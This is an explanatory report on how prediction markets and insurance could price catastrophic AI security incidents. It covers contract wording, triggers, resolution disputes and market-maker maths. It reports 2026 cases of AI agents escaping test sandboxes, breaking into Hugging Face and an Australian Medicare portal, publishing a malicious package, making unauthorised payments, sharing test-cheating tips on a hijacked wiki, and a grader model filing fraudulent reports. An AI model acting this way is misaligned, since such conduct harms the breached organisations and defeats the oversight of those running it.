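# Pricing catastrophic AI security incidents with prediction markets and insurance

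## What is being priced, and what a price can do

Prediction markets and insurance both put a price on an event that may never happen. In a prediction market, people trade contracts that pay out if a stated event occurs, while an insurer agrees to bear someone else's loss for a fee. Since the summer of 2026, AI security incidents have been a new and difficult candidate for both. An AI security incident is a breach, outage or theft in computer systems caused by an AI system acting on its own, by an attacker using AI, or by the failure of an AI system that others depend on. Rare incidents with losses of a billion dollars or more are the hardest to price, because insurers have hardly any past claims to work from.

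### The incidents of 2026

The breach of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, raised this issue. In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could exploit software flaws. The models were supposed to have no internet access, but they got online, entered Hugging Face's servers to look for answers to the test, and took credentials and some private data. Nobody had instructed them to do this. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July. OpenAI's own monitoring raised an alert on 19 July, and the company linked its models to the breach the next day, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026).

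Anthropic then reviewed 141,006 of its own test runs in which its model Claude could have reached the internet, and found six in which Claude had broken into real systems belonging to three organisations. Two of the three did not notice until Anthropic contacted them, and Anthropic had not yet reached the third when it published *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). In one run, Claude put a malicious software package on a public registry, where it stayed for about an hour. Fifteen real systems ran it, including one at a security company that Claude had no information about. On 5 August, Meta disclosed that one of its models had hacked another company after an error by Irregular, the testing firm that Anthropic had also been using (Reuters, 2026).

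In September, OpenAI set up a voluntary scheme for publishing cases of misalignment, meaning behaviour that a model's developer did not authorise and would not have wanted. It began with six reports in *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*, counted 19 cases by 16 October, the earliest from January and the latest from 6 October. Most date from May or June, and months passed before OpenAI discovered or disclosed them. In one, an agent got round the access controls of a government website and downloaded 24 years of hospital bed data. In another, a model made a payment from a cryptocurrency wallet that its testers had not given it. In the latest, a model that OpenAI uses as an automated grader tried to upload fraudulent reports of its findings. That is misconduct but hardly a break-in, so not all of the cases count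 as breaches.

By 26 September OpenAI had notified over 100 organisations of misaligned agent activity, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI's rogue AI problem grows as more than 100 organizations receive warnings* (2026). Its agents had also taken over a German wiki and used it to swap tips on cheating in their tests. According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI did not say when it had learned of this, and it argued that the industry has no standard for disclosing such incidents.

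This record offers something like a frequency on which to base a price, but almost no information about the size of losses. Six runs in 141,006 is about one in 23,500, but that rate comes from only one company's tests, with the usual safeguards off and an internet connection open that should have been closed. The incidents at OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had caused no reported damage by late August, according to Reuters' *As AI agents go rogue, cyber insurers are adapting their policies* (2026).

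Another difficulty for insurers is that they wrote most of their cyber policies with a human intruder in mind. The law firm Reed Smith warns policyholders that most such policies refer to unauthorised access by a person. Morgan Lewis' *When a Cyber Loss Has No Conventional Hacker* (2026) points out that an AI agent may also do its damage with a password that its owner gave it, in which case there may be no unauthorised access at the outset and no conventional hacker. Several insurers told Reuters that they were reviewing their wording.

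### Three kinds of incident

An AI system may act on its own, as OpenAI's models did at Hugging Face. An attacker may use AI as a tool. In November 2025, Anthropic reported that a group it believed was backed by the Chinese state had used Claude to attack about thirty organisations and had got into a few. An AI system that other businesses rely on may also stop working, as on 3 September 2026, when ChatGPT, Claude and Grok had overlapping outages. *ChatGPT, Claude, Grok, and Gemini Hit by Rare Overlapping Outages* (Ticong, 2026) described this as a problem for firms that keep a second AI provider as their fallback.

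The distinction matters for pricing because the useful evidence and the party who could prevent the loss differ in each case. Outages are frequent and public, so underwriters have data they can use. IEEE ComSoc's *Ookla: AI platform reliability decreases as outages surge* reports that the network-testing company Ookla counted 51 days of high disruption on AI platforms in the first quarter of 2026, up from 6 in the same quarter of 2025. When an attacker uses AI, much depends on the victim's own defences, which insurers have long experience of judging. When an agent breaks out of a test, the developer running the test has nearly all the means of prevention and, at first, nearly all the information.

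### How an event contract and an insurance policy work

An event contract pays $1 if a stated event happens and nothing if it does not. Take an invented one, and call it the example contract: it pays if, in 2027, an AI agent enters computer systems its operator had no right to enter, and total losses reach $1 billion. Suppose it trades at 2 cents. Two traders with different opinions would work out their average profit from buying it as follows:

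- Trader who believes the chance is 3%: 0.03 × $1 − $0.02 = a gain of 1 cent
- Trader who believes the chance is 1%: 0.01 × $1 − $0.02 = a loss of 1 cent

The trader who thinks a disaster is more likely buys, and the other trader sells. If traders with the higher estimate bet more money, the price rises until buying no longer looks attractive, which is why people read a price of 2 cents as a probability of roughly 2%. Such a contract would not have paid out for any of the 2026 incidents described above. Agents did enter systems without authorization, but the losses were far below the threshold.

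An insurance policy starts from a particular customer's loss. The customer pays a premium, and the insurer pays for the damage up to a maximum, the policy limit. To set the premium, the insurer begins with the expected loss, which is the probability of a loss in a year times its average size, and adds its running costs and a margin for the chance that its estimate is wrong. For a business with a 1% chance each year of losing $5 million, the sum might look like this:

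- Expected loss: 0.01 × $5 million = $50,000
- Premium: $50,000 + $20,000 for costs + $30,000 for uncertainty = $100,000

The premium is 2% of the policy limit, although the insurer believes the probability of a loss is 1%, so anyone who read the premium as a forecast would overstate the risk by a factor of two. For AI agents, the margin above the expected loss could easily exceed the rest of the premium. An insurer that could only narrow the probability to between 0.2% and 5% would face an expected loss of anywhere from $10,000 to $250,000, and might well refuse to offer coverage.

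The two instruments also protect their buyers differently. Suppose a hospital buys a million example contracts for $20,000 without driving up the price. If an agent causes $1 billion of losses at banks, the hospital collects $1 million even though it suffered no damage. If an agent wrecks the hospital's own records and the total loss is $900 million, the hospital collects nothing. An insurance policy would pay only in the second case. An insurer can also question the customer, inspect its systems and require precautions before agreeing to cover it. A trader on an exchange knows only what is public or has been leaked.

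### Forecast and incentive

People hope that a price on AI incidents will do two things, though even a good price may not do both. The first is to give outsiders a forecast of how likely an incident is. The second is to give the company that could prevent the incident an incentive to do so, by making it pay for the risk.

Suppose the example contract is correctly priced at 2 cents, one developer's agents account for all the risk, and the loss would be exactly $1 billion. The expected loss is then $20 million a year. Suppose the developer could halve the probability by spending $6 million a year on isolating its tests. This would reduce the expected loss by $10 million a year, so the spending is worthwhile overall. But most of the damage would fall on other people. If the developer expects to bear only 30% of it, through lawsuits and lost customers, it would save only $3 million a year, so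 it doesn't spend the $6 million. The accurate forecast doesn't change this calculation. If the developer spent the money anyway, the contract would fall from 2 cents to 1 and some traders would profit, but the developer would be $3 million a year worse off.

If the developer had to insure the full billion, assuming anyone would sell the cover, and its premium were $10 million lower for isolating its tests, the discount would cover the cost of isolation. This incentive would remain even if the insurer overestimated the risk. If it wrongly believed the probability to be 4%, its premium would be a poor forecast, but the discount for halving the risk would be $20 million and the developer would still isolate its tests. Underestimates do more harm, because an insurer that believed the probability to be 1% would offer a discount of only $5 million, less than the precaution costs. An insurer that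 charged careful and careless developers the same premium would create no incentive for care. It would probably weaken the existing one, since a company takes less trouble to avoid losses that someone else will bear, an effect that economists call moral hazard.

Forecasts that nobody acts on are common outside AI too. In a 2026 essay in Asterisk, the head of the forecasting company FutureSearch sorted several thousand potentially useful prediction markets by the good they might do. The author, a former chief technology officer of the forecasting site Metaculus, concedes that Metaculus has produced thousands of well-calibrated forecasts over ten years with minimal effect on institutions. The exchange Kalshi ran weekly questions on COVID-19 cases from 2021, but no hospital system or disease agency seems to have used them. They may have been right not to, since trading averaged only $8,000 a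 market. A contract on German cases stood at 3% a week before the Omicron variant hit, then paid out. One such result proves little, since 3% of events given a 3% chance should happen, but the essay lists several big misses in that series.

The same essay finds real demand for prices on wars, with energy traders and shipping companies as the clearest beneficiaries. But it explains that a story must already be large to attract enough traders for a useful probability. Public markets are therefore better at following a known danger than at detecting a new one, which limits their use for AI incidents. Traders could not have priced the incidents under way at OpenAI in June 2026, because OpenAI itself did not know about most of them.

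OpenAI missed or failed to act on several warning signs in the weeks before the Hugging Face breach, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). OpenAI says that an internal team saw agents using an improvised message board and reaching the internet in late May, and that the leaders who handled a related security incident in July did not grasp what this meant. A premium that depended on monitoring might have led OpenAI to look more closely at the warning signs in May, or it might equally have led only to better-looking answers on the insurer's questionnaire. OpenAI tightened its safeguards after the breach without any insurer requiring it, so embarrassment and the fear of a worse incident already provide some incentive. A price has to be judged by how much it adds to that incentive.

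### Who would use the price

To decide how much to spend on containment and whether to run a dangerous test at all, a developer needs to know how much a given safeguard lowers the risk from its own models. The example contract doesn't show this, because it covers every developer's agents and its price would barely move if one company improved its procedures. An insurance premium for one company comes much closer to showing it, because the premium falls when that company adds the safeguard.

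Deployers, the businesses that put AI models to use, have a more ordinary decision to make about whether to let an agent into the payroll system, with which permissions, and whether to insure against the result. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) cites surveys in which about 60% of business leaders said they had slowed their adoption of AI for fear of errors, and over 90% wanted insurance designed for it. The lead author works for a company that underwrites AI, and business leaders who say they want insurance may not pay for it. Still, a deployer that receives two quotes for the same agent, one with access to customer data and one without, can use the difference to help decide whether to grant that access.

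A prediction market's price can help insurers check their own view of the risk. Trout and colleagues describe the risk from advanced AI agents as "largely unpriced and invisible", because most of it falls under older policies that neither mention nor exclude AI, an arrangement known as silent coverage. The insurer carries this risk without having estimated it, and the policyholder pays nothing extra for taking it, so these policies provide neither a forecast of the risk nor an incentive to reduce it. Nearly half of the underwriters surveyed at Lloyd's, the London insurance market, thought their customers managed AI risk adequately, while in another survey only one business in five claimed to have a mature system for governing autonomous agents. The surveys differed in their questions and respondents, but the gap is wide enough that an outside estimate would be useful. That estimate would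 have to be independent, because if traders took their figure from premiums and underwriters took theirs from the market, each would be copying the other.

Regulators would want to know the overall level of risk, since they must decide which precautions to impose on everyone. After Meta's disclosure, the Office of Senator Blunt Rochester (2026) published a letter calling for federal testing standards, containment requirements and disclosure obligations for evaluations of the most capable models. At a probability of 2%, the incident in the example contract represents at least $20 million a year in expected losses. A containment rule that cost the industry $200 million a year would be hard to justify on that incident alone, but it would be easy to justify if the probability were 30%. A disclosure rule would make the price more accurate. Trout and colleagues want governments to make disclosure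 of severe AI incidents mandatory, much as American securities rules already do for cyber incidents. Until disclosure is mandatory, traders and underwriters will depend on what developers choose to publish.

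## Defining the incident and deciding whether it happened

The example contract pays if an AI agent in 2027 enters computer systems that its operator had no right to enter, and total losses reach $1 billion. No exchange could settle it in that form. One problem is that the wording covers deliberate attacks as well as agents that break out of a test, because a criminal who runs an agent is also an operator with no right to enter. The wording also leaves open which losses count and who decides. Whoever writes such a contract has to decide these points before trading starts. Insurers face nearly the same choices when they write a trigger, the condition that makes a policy or bond pay.

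### What counts as caused by AI

The cause is usually the hardest term to define. Leung, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk*, point out that AI may be the cause of a loss, the tool someone used to bring it about, the product that failed, or merely part of the background. Suppose criminals use a chatbot to write an email, an employee clicks on the link, and ordinary malware locks a hospital's records. If a contract defined AI incidents broadly enough to include this, its price would soon reflect the risk of cybercrime in general, because most criminals will use AI to write their emails.

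One way to narrow the definition is to require that the incident would not have happened without AI. *Will AI cause an incident resulting in $1b of losses*, a market on Manifold, where people trade mostly with play money, uses this test for incidents that cause $1 billion in losses or 100 deaths. Lawyers often use the same test, but it requires a judgement about what would have happened without AI. A skilled team of human hackers could have carried out most attacks, given enough time, so anyone who took the test literally could nearly always rule No. The market's creator has ruled on unclear cases in the comments. An event counts if a human tells an AI to cause a disaster and leaves the planning to it, but not if the human plans the disaster and uses the AI as a research assistant.

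Metaculus instead asks about AI malfunctions. Its question, *Before 2032, will we see an event precipitated by AI malfunction*, has a threshold of 100 deaths or $1 billion in damage (in 2021 dollars). According to *Probability of AI caused disaster*, a comparison of such questions on the forum LessWrong, the AI has to behave unexpectedly, and disasters don't count if a human ordered them or if they resulted from human negligence, such as failing to monitor the AI.

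Metaculus's exclusion of negligence is a poor fit for the incidents of 2026. OpenAI missed or failed to act on several warning signs before its models broke into Hugging Face. If that breach had cost $1 billion, Metaculus could reasonably have called it negligence and resolved the question No. But when a trader on Manifold described a case in which humans neglected the regular checks their contract required, the creator of the Manifold question called it "a clear YES". The two questions have the same threshold but could resolve in opposite ways on the same facts, and anyone who compares their prices has to allow for this.

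A test based on fault has a different weakness, because people can approve an AI's actions without reviewing them. Manifold's *Thousands of deaths / billions of dollars in damage* treats AI as the primary cause if it is legally or morally at fault. When a bridge designed by an AI collapses, the AI is at fault if no human reviewed the design, but an engineer who signed off on it would be at fault instead. This works well enough for bridges, but a company running thousands of software agents could have an employee click "approve" on every action without reading it, and its AI would never be at fault.

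The definition must also specify what counts as AI. In *What could small scale disasters from AI look like*, a LessWrong discussion of a draft almost identical to the Metaculus question, one reply raised MCAS, the Boeing flight-control software that investigators linked to two fatal crashes. MCAS was not AI, but a similar system with a small machine-learning component would have been hard to classify. AI is a little easier to distinguish in break-ins, because an agent chooses its own next steps while ordinary malware follows a script, though malware that consults a language model once, to guess a password, would still be disputed.

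### Losses and the threshold

A fall in share prices is the quickest loss to measure but probably the worst to use. When the Chinese company DeepSeek's model became popular in January 2025, technology shares lost something like $1 trillion, and a reader of *Probability of AI caused disaster* asked whether that counted as damage from AI. Two of the questions in the comparison did not explicitly rule it out. Manifold excludes share-price falls that follow an embarrassment and crashes that soon reverse. This leaves direct losses, such as the cost of restoring systems, lost trade, stolen money and compensation. These are close to what an insurer would pay for, but companies publish them late or not at all.

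The contract also has to define what counts as a single event. By late September OpenAI had warned over 100 organisations about its agents' activity. If 100 of them had each lost $10 million, the total would have been $1 billion, and the ruling would have depended on whether 100 break-ins over several months counted as one incident. The contract might add the losses together if it groups them by a shared cause, such as the same faulty test environment, but not if it treats each victim separately.

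Changing this definition later is unfair to people who have already traded. Manifold's *Will AI be blamed for ≥1,000 deaths by end of 2035?* requires the deaths to come from one incident or a clearly linked chain of incidents, but in December 2025 its creator agreed that deaths from a fleet of self-driving cars, added up over the years, would count too. People who had bet against a catastrophe could now lose their bets because of accumulated road deaths. The market based on fault, by contrast, counts only damage within three days, so it would miss much of the cost of a cyberattack, whose victims can spend weeks or months rebuilding.

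Existing questions use dollar thresholds ranging from $100,000 to $1 trillion. Manifold's *What AI safety incidents will occur in 2025?* uses the lower figure for a serious incident, and *Probability of AI caused disaster* covers a Manifold question on disasters before 2070 that uses the higher one. Events that meet a low threshold happen often enough to check whether traders are accurate, but frequent small breaches are weak evidence about catastrophes. A market with a high threshold may run for decades without resolving Yes. A series of contracts at $10 million, $100 million and $1 billion would be a sensible compromise, since the smaller ones would provide a track record.

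Thresholds that combine deaths and dollars need particular care. Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* describes a 2026 survey about an event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage. This threshold equates one death with $2 billion of damage, compared with $10 million in the Metaculus question. Forecasts of the Institute's event are probably mainly forecasts of deaths, so they would be of little use to someone insuring computer systems.

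Estimates of a loss also change, so a contract should not settle on the first one. Kalshi had promised to resolve a market on the television audience for the 2025 Oscars when a major news source published the figures. The New York Times published a number within minutes and a higher one the next day. The prediction-market column *Mantic Monday* reports that Kalshi kept to the first number, and traders who had bet on the correct one lost. Estimates of the damage from a cyberattack can change much more than that.

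### The closing date and the Medicare breach

An OpenAI agent's breach of an Australian Medicare portal shows how much depends on the closing date. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs what happened from documents tabled in parliament:

- **19 June:** An internal agent without the usual safeguards, whose task was to research medical spending, fails to get non-public data from one government health body. It then hacks into a statistics portal belonging to Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare.
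- **12 August:** By this date OpenAI's security team has documented the case, after a review covering billions of training and evaluation runs.
- **10 September:** OpenAI emails Services Australia, using an address meant for tips from the public. Staff find the email about 36 hours later.
- **15 September:** Services Australia confirms that the vulnerability exists. The prime minister's office hears of the incident several days later.

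Prime Minister Anthony Albanese had made the breach public by the morning of 24 September, Australian time, 97 days after the break-in (SBS News, *OpenAI agent hacked Medicare, Albanese reveals*, 2026). The agent had reached public and non-public files, according to Coker's *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* (2026), but Albanese said there was no sign that it had accessed personal information.

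If an exchange had listed a version of the example contract that closed on 31 July 2026, it would have resolved No with the $1 billion threshold, as it would have on any other date. Without the threshold, and with every organisation's systems included, it would have resolved Yes because of the breach at Hugging Face, not because of Medicare. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* recounts that Hugging Face attributed the breach to an autonomous agent in its disclosure of 16 July.

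A contract limited to government systems would have been settled incorrectly. On 31 July the Australian government did not know about the break-in, and OpenAI may not have known either. The exchange would have ruled No and paid the people who had bet against the event, even though it had happened six weeks earlier.

The remedy is to set two dates, one for the event and a later one for the evidence. If the contract had covered break-ins up to 31 July and accepted evidence until the following January, it would have resolved Yes in September. Many existing questions have only one date. Manifold's *Will there be an AI loss of control incident* covers uncontrolled AI doing over $100 million of damage in 2026. It requires public documentation by 31 December 2026, so an incident in mid-December would have to become public within about two weeks. The price of such a contract depends on both the probability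 of an incident and the speed of disclosure, so slower disclosure would lower the price even if the risk stayed the same. If a trader puts the chance of an incident at 3% and expects only two-thirds of incidents to become public in time, the contract is worth 2 cents to that trader.

A long wait for evidence has drawbacks too, because it ties up traders' money and some people learn the answer before other traders do. By 12 August, staff at OpenAI knew how a contract on government systems ought to resolve. The exchange could stop trading on the closing date and use the wait only to collect evidence, but outsiders would then lose a price that moves with the news. A three-month wait would have narrowly missed the Medicare case. OpenAI's publication scheme, begun in September, includes a case from January, so a year seems safer.

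The date of a break-in can depend on the time zone. The AI Incident Database's *Government of Australia* page gives 18 June for the Medicare breach. The breach happened between four and five in the morning on 19 June in Canberra, when it was still 18 June in California, so both dates are defensible. If a breach happened on New Year's Eve, the choice of time zone could decide whether it counts under a contract that ends on 31 December.

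### Who rules, and on what evidence

The simplest arrangement is to let one named person decide. Manifold's *The first real AI safety incident will occur* takes its prediction from an article by the Forbes writer Rob Toews, and resolves according to what Toews later says about it. The rule is clear, but traders are forecasting how Toews will judge his own prediction. A trader called ProjectVictory, who had found many of Toews' earlier rulings questionable, responded by creating the 2025 incidents market with stricter criteria. For an incident to count as misaligned behaviour, someone had to demonstrate unambiguously that the AI had acted maliciously and intentionally, in pursuit of goals its users and developers had not intended.

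This drew much the same complaint. Another trader quoted the standard, "directly and unambiguously", and predicted that nothing would ever meet it, so traders would learn more about the person ruling than about AI. The trader suggested rewording the question as "Will I believe that..." or relying on a public database of incidents. ProjectVictory replied that official confirmation of the AI's direct involvement would be enough, which is a far easier standard to meet than the written one. The Hugging Face breach would meet it, because OpenAI confirmed that its models were responsible. Whether the breach meets the written criteria is doubtful. The models were looking for the answers to a test, so their goal was arguably the one they had been given, and it is hard to see what evidence would prove malice in software.

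A looser standard can look adequate because no incident has tested it. In *Will an infrastructure disaster costing >$1B in a G20 country*, dschwarz and will_aldred (2023) asked on Metaculus whether people would widely attribute such a disaster to an AI cyberattack before 2025. No such disaster happened, and the question resolved No two weeks after it closed. If a power grid had failed and one government had blamed AI while another denied it, the vagueness of "widely" would have made the question hard to resolve.

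If a contract relies on one outside source, somebody may also tamper with that source. *Mantic Monday* describes a Polymarket contract on whether Russia would capture the Ukrainian town of Myrnohrad. The contract depended on maps from the Institute for the Study of War, a research group. Hours before the ruling, the map changed to show a Russian advance that had not taken place. Polymarket resolved the contract Yes, and the advance then disappeared from the map. The institute called the change unapproved and dismissed a member of staff. A small database of AI incidents would be at least as vulnerable to tampering if millions of dollars depended on an entry.

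The developer's own account is often the best evidence, and its wording can matter. OpenAI emailed Services Australia about a "security vulnerability" and explained that a model had found a way to make the server carry out instructions, and had used it to read internal files and create a small test file. That amounts to a break-in, but a busy official could have mistaken the email for a routine bug report.

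Exchanges differ in who weighs the evidence. At Kalshi, a staff member decides. Polymarket, which runs on cryptocurrency, leaves rulings to holders of a token called UMA. They stake their tokens on an answer, and those on the losing side forfeit tokens to the winners. Each voter therefore has a reason to vote the way they expect the others to vote. The system depends on voters expecting each other to choose the true answer, so it should work best on questions where the truth is plain.

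*Mantic Monday* gives two examples of disputed rulings. In the first, traders bet over $100 million on whether Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, would wear a suit. He appeared in a smart jacket that most news organisations would not call a suit, and the voters who resolve the market ruled No. He kept wearing similar outfits and journalists began to call them suits, so the voters had to choose between their own precedent and the way the press now used the word. They changed sides several times before settling on No. *Mantic Monday* treats this as an honest disagreement about an unclear rule.

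The other example was a real failure. In March 2025, people who had bet that Ukraine would agree to a minerals deal with the United States pushed for a Yes ruling, even though the deal had already fallen through. Polymarket's staff were away and few voters were paying attention. A Polymarket employee recommended No with two minutes left, too late to change the vote, and Polymarket then switched its recommendation to Yes. The final vote was 99% Yes.

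In June 2026, $345 million on Polymarket was stuck because traders could not agree whether an interim agreement with Iran satisfied a contract that required a "permanent" peace (Dina, 2026, *Polymarket's $345 million Iran peace bet is stuck because nobody can agree*). Kalshi had a market on whether Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, would leave office before 1 March 2026. After he was killed, traders filed a $54 million class action accusing Kalshi of using a "death carveout" in the rules to avoid paying them (Fox Business, *Prediction market Kalshi sued over $54M Iranian leader bets*). An exchange has good reasons not to reward people for a death, but many traders evidently read a contract's title and not its exclusions. A contract called "AI agent causes $1 billion breach" that excluded negligence would invite the same kind of lawsuit.

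Few of these arrangements include a proper appeal. On Manifold, traders can argue with the creator in the comments, and at Kalshi the dissatisfied traders went to court. An appeal would be especially useful for AI incidents, because the first public account of a break-in may be wrong about whose agent was responsible, or whether an agent was involved at all.

### Four kinds of insurance trigger

An ordinary insurance policy pays after the policyholder documents its loss and the insurer checks the figures and whether the policy covers the cause. AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* (2026) discusses three other triggers for catastrophe bonds, whose investors lose their money if a stated disaster happens. The bonds could pay out based on damages awarded by a court, a measured event, or total losses across the industry passing a set level.

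| Trigger | Likely speed | Accuracy | Gap between payout and loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proven loss | Months, or years in a dispute | High, once both sides agree on the figures | Small, apart from the policy limit and the part the customer bears |
| Court award | Years | High on liability | Small for victims who win, total for those who never sue |
| Measured event | Days or weeks | High on the measurement, lower on whether it signals a disaster | Potentially large |
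| Industry loss index | Months, with later revisions | Depends on what insurers report | Potentially large for any one company |

Insurance that pays out on a measured event pays fastest, but the payment may bear little relation to the damage. Suppose two hospitals each buy cover that pays $10 million if a named AI service is down for more than 12 hours. One loses $14 million in an outage of 11 hours and receives nothing. The other loses $3 million in a different outage of 13 hours and receives $10 million. Insurers call this mismatch basis risk. Outsiders can easily time an outage, but it is harder for them to verify that an agent has broken out of a test. AI Frontiers suggests measuring whether an AI has gained access to resources above some threshold, but the developer would normally hold the logs, and its own payment would often depend on them.

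An index avoids arguments about which developer caused a loss, but someone must still decide which losses to attribute to AI. AI Frontiers warns that an index could weaken developers' incentive to take care, because they share the cost of one another's failures. An index built from insurance claims also leaves out uninsured damage. If insurers covered a quarter of the losses in a $1 billion incident, the index would show $250 million.

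AI Frontiers proposes combining two triggers. A measured event would move investors' money into escrow, and the money would go to victims once a court confirmed liability. This has the advantage of preventing investors from withdrawing the money after an incident, but victims would wait as long as they do for any other court award.

That wait can be very long, as the drug company Merck found after the NotPetya attack. The malware, which the American and British governments attributed to the Russian military, spread from Ukraine to companies around the world in June 2017. Merck claimed about $1.4 billion under its property policies, but its insurers refused to pay, citing an exclusion for "hostile or warlike action" by a government. Both sides accepted that the malware had wrecked Merck's computers, but they disagreed about whether an exclusion written with armed conflict in mind applied to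 an attack on a company's software.

Merck sued its insurers in 2018. A New Jersey judge ruled in its favour in December 2021, partly because insurers had known about state-backed cyberattacks for years and had not changed their policy wording. An appeal court agreed in May 2023. The remaining insurers settled in January 2024, six and a half years after the attack and shortly before the state's supreme court was due to hear the case. The supreme court therefore never ruled, so a bond whose payout depends on a final judgment needs a rule for cases that settle.

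American courts usually read an unclear exclusion against the insurer that wrote it, which helps policyholders. An exchange has no equivalent rule, because any reading that favours one trader costs another money. But an event contract has the advantage that it only needs to establish the size of the damage, not who must pay for it. By early 2018 Merck had reported hundreds of millions of dollars in NotPetya costs in its accounts, and a contract on the damage could have used those figures while lawyers were still disputing the insurance coverage.

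### The example contract rewritten

A more usable version of the example contract might pay $1 if all of these conditions hold:

- **Event:** During 2027, in Coordinated Universal Time, an AI agent gains access to a computer system without the owner's permission. An AI agent is software in which a general-purpose AI model chooses and carries out its own successive steps.
- **Cause:** No person told the agent to enter that system, or to enter other people's systems without permission. Telling it to attack a test target does not count as such an instruction. Careless supervision does not prevent payment.
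- **Loss:** Direct losses from the break-in reach $1 billion by 31 December 2028, counting restoration, lost trade, stolen money and compensation, but not falls in share prices. Break-ins that result from the same failure at the same company count as one event.
- **Evidence:** By the same date, the developer, a victim, a public authority or a court has published an account of the cause, and company accounts, official reports or insurers' estimates support the loss.
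- **Ruling:** Three people named before trading opens, none of whom may trade the contract or work for an AI developer, decide what is more likely than not. They publish their reasons, and a second panel hears one appeal.

If the Medicare breach had happened in 2027, it would have met the conditions on event and cause and failed only on the loss. The agent's task was to research medical spending, nobody is known to have told it to hack anything, and the facts came out well within the time allowed. The Hugging Face breach would probably also have failed only on the loss. Without the sentence about test targets, however, the definition might have excluded that breach because OpenAI had set its models to exploit software flaws.

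Many serious incidents would still not be counted. An agent with a valid password to a payroll system could destroy every record in it without any unauthorized access. The theft of military secrets might do enormous harm without causing a financial loss that anyone could calculate. Some break-ins would never come to light, because victims may not notice them, as two of Anthropic's victims did not, and a less forthcoming developer could keep quiet. Compensation may also come too late to count, since lawsuits over a break-in in December 2027 would hardly have begun by the deadline for evidence a year later.

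The condition on cause excludes attacks by criminals who use AI as a tool, although a billion-dollar loss may well be more likely to come from them than from an agent acting on its own. These attacks need a separate contract. Including them here would raise the price, but the higher price wouldn't show whether traders were worried about developers' containment or about everyone else's defences.

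## Running a prediction market on an unlikely incident

An exchange could list the rewritten example contract and still get no useful price, because few people would have a reason to trade it. Suppose the contract trades at 2 cents. Someone who thinks that is too high can sell, collecting 2 cents and depositing 98 cents of their own to cover the possible payout. If no incident occurs, they earn about 2% in a year, which is less than a savings account might pay. Someone who thinks 2 cents is too low can buy, but even if the true chance is 4%, they will lose their whole stake in 24 years out of 25.

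### Why so few people trade long shots

The example contract would have few natural sellers, because nearly everyone with a stake in AI incidents is on the same side. Hospitals, banks, insurers and the developer whose agent caused the incident would all lose money in a large breach, so they might want to buy the contract but would not want to sell it. In a wheat market, by contrast, farmers lose money when the price falls and bakers lose money when it rises, so each has a reason to take on the other's risk. Katten's *Trading on Tomorrow* (2026), a law firm's survey of the industry, names the shortage of counterparties for rare events as an obstacle to using event contracts as a hedge.

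*A Portfolio Underwriting AMM for Tail Liquidity in Rare-Event Prediction Markets* (Li, Chaliasos and Xu, 2026) measures how thin these markets are, using order books (lists of standing offers) copied from Polymarket on 24 September 2026. Of 11,038 active markets, 673 had at least two weeks left to run and an unlikely side priced between half a cent and 5 cents. In 93% of those 673, nobody could buy 100,000 shares, which each pay $1 if the bet wins, for less than twice the mid price (halfway between the best offers to buy and sell).

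The 159 markets with at least $100,000 of standing offers were fairly deep, and 10,000 shares in them typically cost 1.12 times the mid price. In the other 514, the same number of shares typically cost 6.6 times the mid price, and 27 of those markets could not supply them at any price. At 6.6 times a mid price of 2 cents, 10,000 shares cost $1,320 instead of $200. The hospital in the earlier example could not have bought the million contracts it wanted for $20,000. Nine more snapshots gave similar results, but all ten came from the same day, so they don't show how the order books change when a story breaks.

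Real-money trading on AI is mostly about which company is ahead. Asterisk's count of Kalshi and Polymarket markets up to March 2026 includes a few dozen on AI, with $25 million in volume, about which labs will have the top models on certain dates. It also includes 2,821 markets on risks of some kind, with $3.8 billion in volume and a median of $82,000 each, but geopolitical risks are the largest group. The count ended before the summer's breaches, so it would have missed any contracts they prompted. Katten's overview of the sectors that event contracts cover, from weather to entertainment, doesn't mention cyberattacks. The questions about AI disasters on Manifold and Metaculus involve little or no real money.

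### A market maker that always quotes a price

One remedy is for a sponsor to pay for a market maker, a program that will always buy or sell at a price set by a formula. Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, devised the most widely used formula, the logarithmic market scoring rule. It keeps a running total of the money traders have paid in:

C = b ln(e^(q1/b) + e^(q2/b))

Here q1 is the number of Yes contracts sold, q2 is the number of No contracts sold, and b is a sum of money the sponsor chooses. A trader pays the amount by which their purchase increases C. The price of a Yes contract at any moment is e^(q1/b) divided by the sum of e^(q1/b) and e^(q2/b), so it rises as people buy Yes and falls as they buy No. The larger b is, the more contracts it takes to move the price.

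Suppose a foundation sponsors the example contract with b = $100,000 and an opening price of 1%. (It gets that opening price by starting the two counts at different numbers.) A trader has done some research and knows that the true chance is 2%. The trader's best move is to buy until the price reaches 2 cents:

- Contracts bought: $100,000 × ln((0.02/0.98) ÷ (0.01/0.99)) = about 70,330
- Cost: $100,000 × ln(0.99/0.98) = about $1,015
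- Average payout: 0.02 × $70,330 = about $1,407
- Average gain: about $391

The trader should stop there, because every further contract would cost more than 2 cents and be worth only 2 cents. The rule is attractive because each trader does best by moving the price to their own estimate, and there is always someone to trade with.

If the incident happens after traders have pushed the price close to $1, they will collect far more than they paid, and the sponsor's loss can approach $100,000 × ln(1/0.01), or about $460,000. If no incident happens, the sponsor can lose at most about $1,000. Because the sponsor knows both limits in advance, the rule is safer to run than an open promise to trade at a fixed price.

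The reward for research is tiny by comparison. An average gain of $391 might pay for an afternoon of an analyst's time, but the analyst would have to accept a 98% chance of losing $1,015 for a 2% chance of making about $69,000. To raise the average gain to $50,000, a modest budget for a serious study of AI containment, the sponsor would have to set b at about $12.8 million and risk losing $59 million, far more than it would cost to hire the analysts directly.

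The rule pays much more for finding a big mistake. If the opening price is 1% and the true chance is 10%, a trader who discovers this gains about $14,400 on average. A sponsored market therefore makes some sense as a standing reward for anyone who can show that the accepted estimate is badly wrong, but it pays too little to justify the work of distinguishing a 1% risk from a 2% one.

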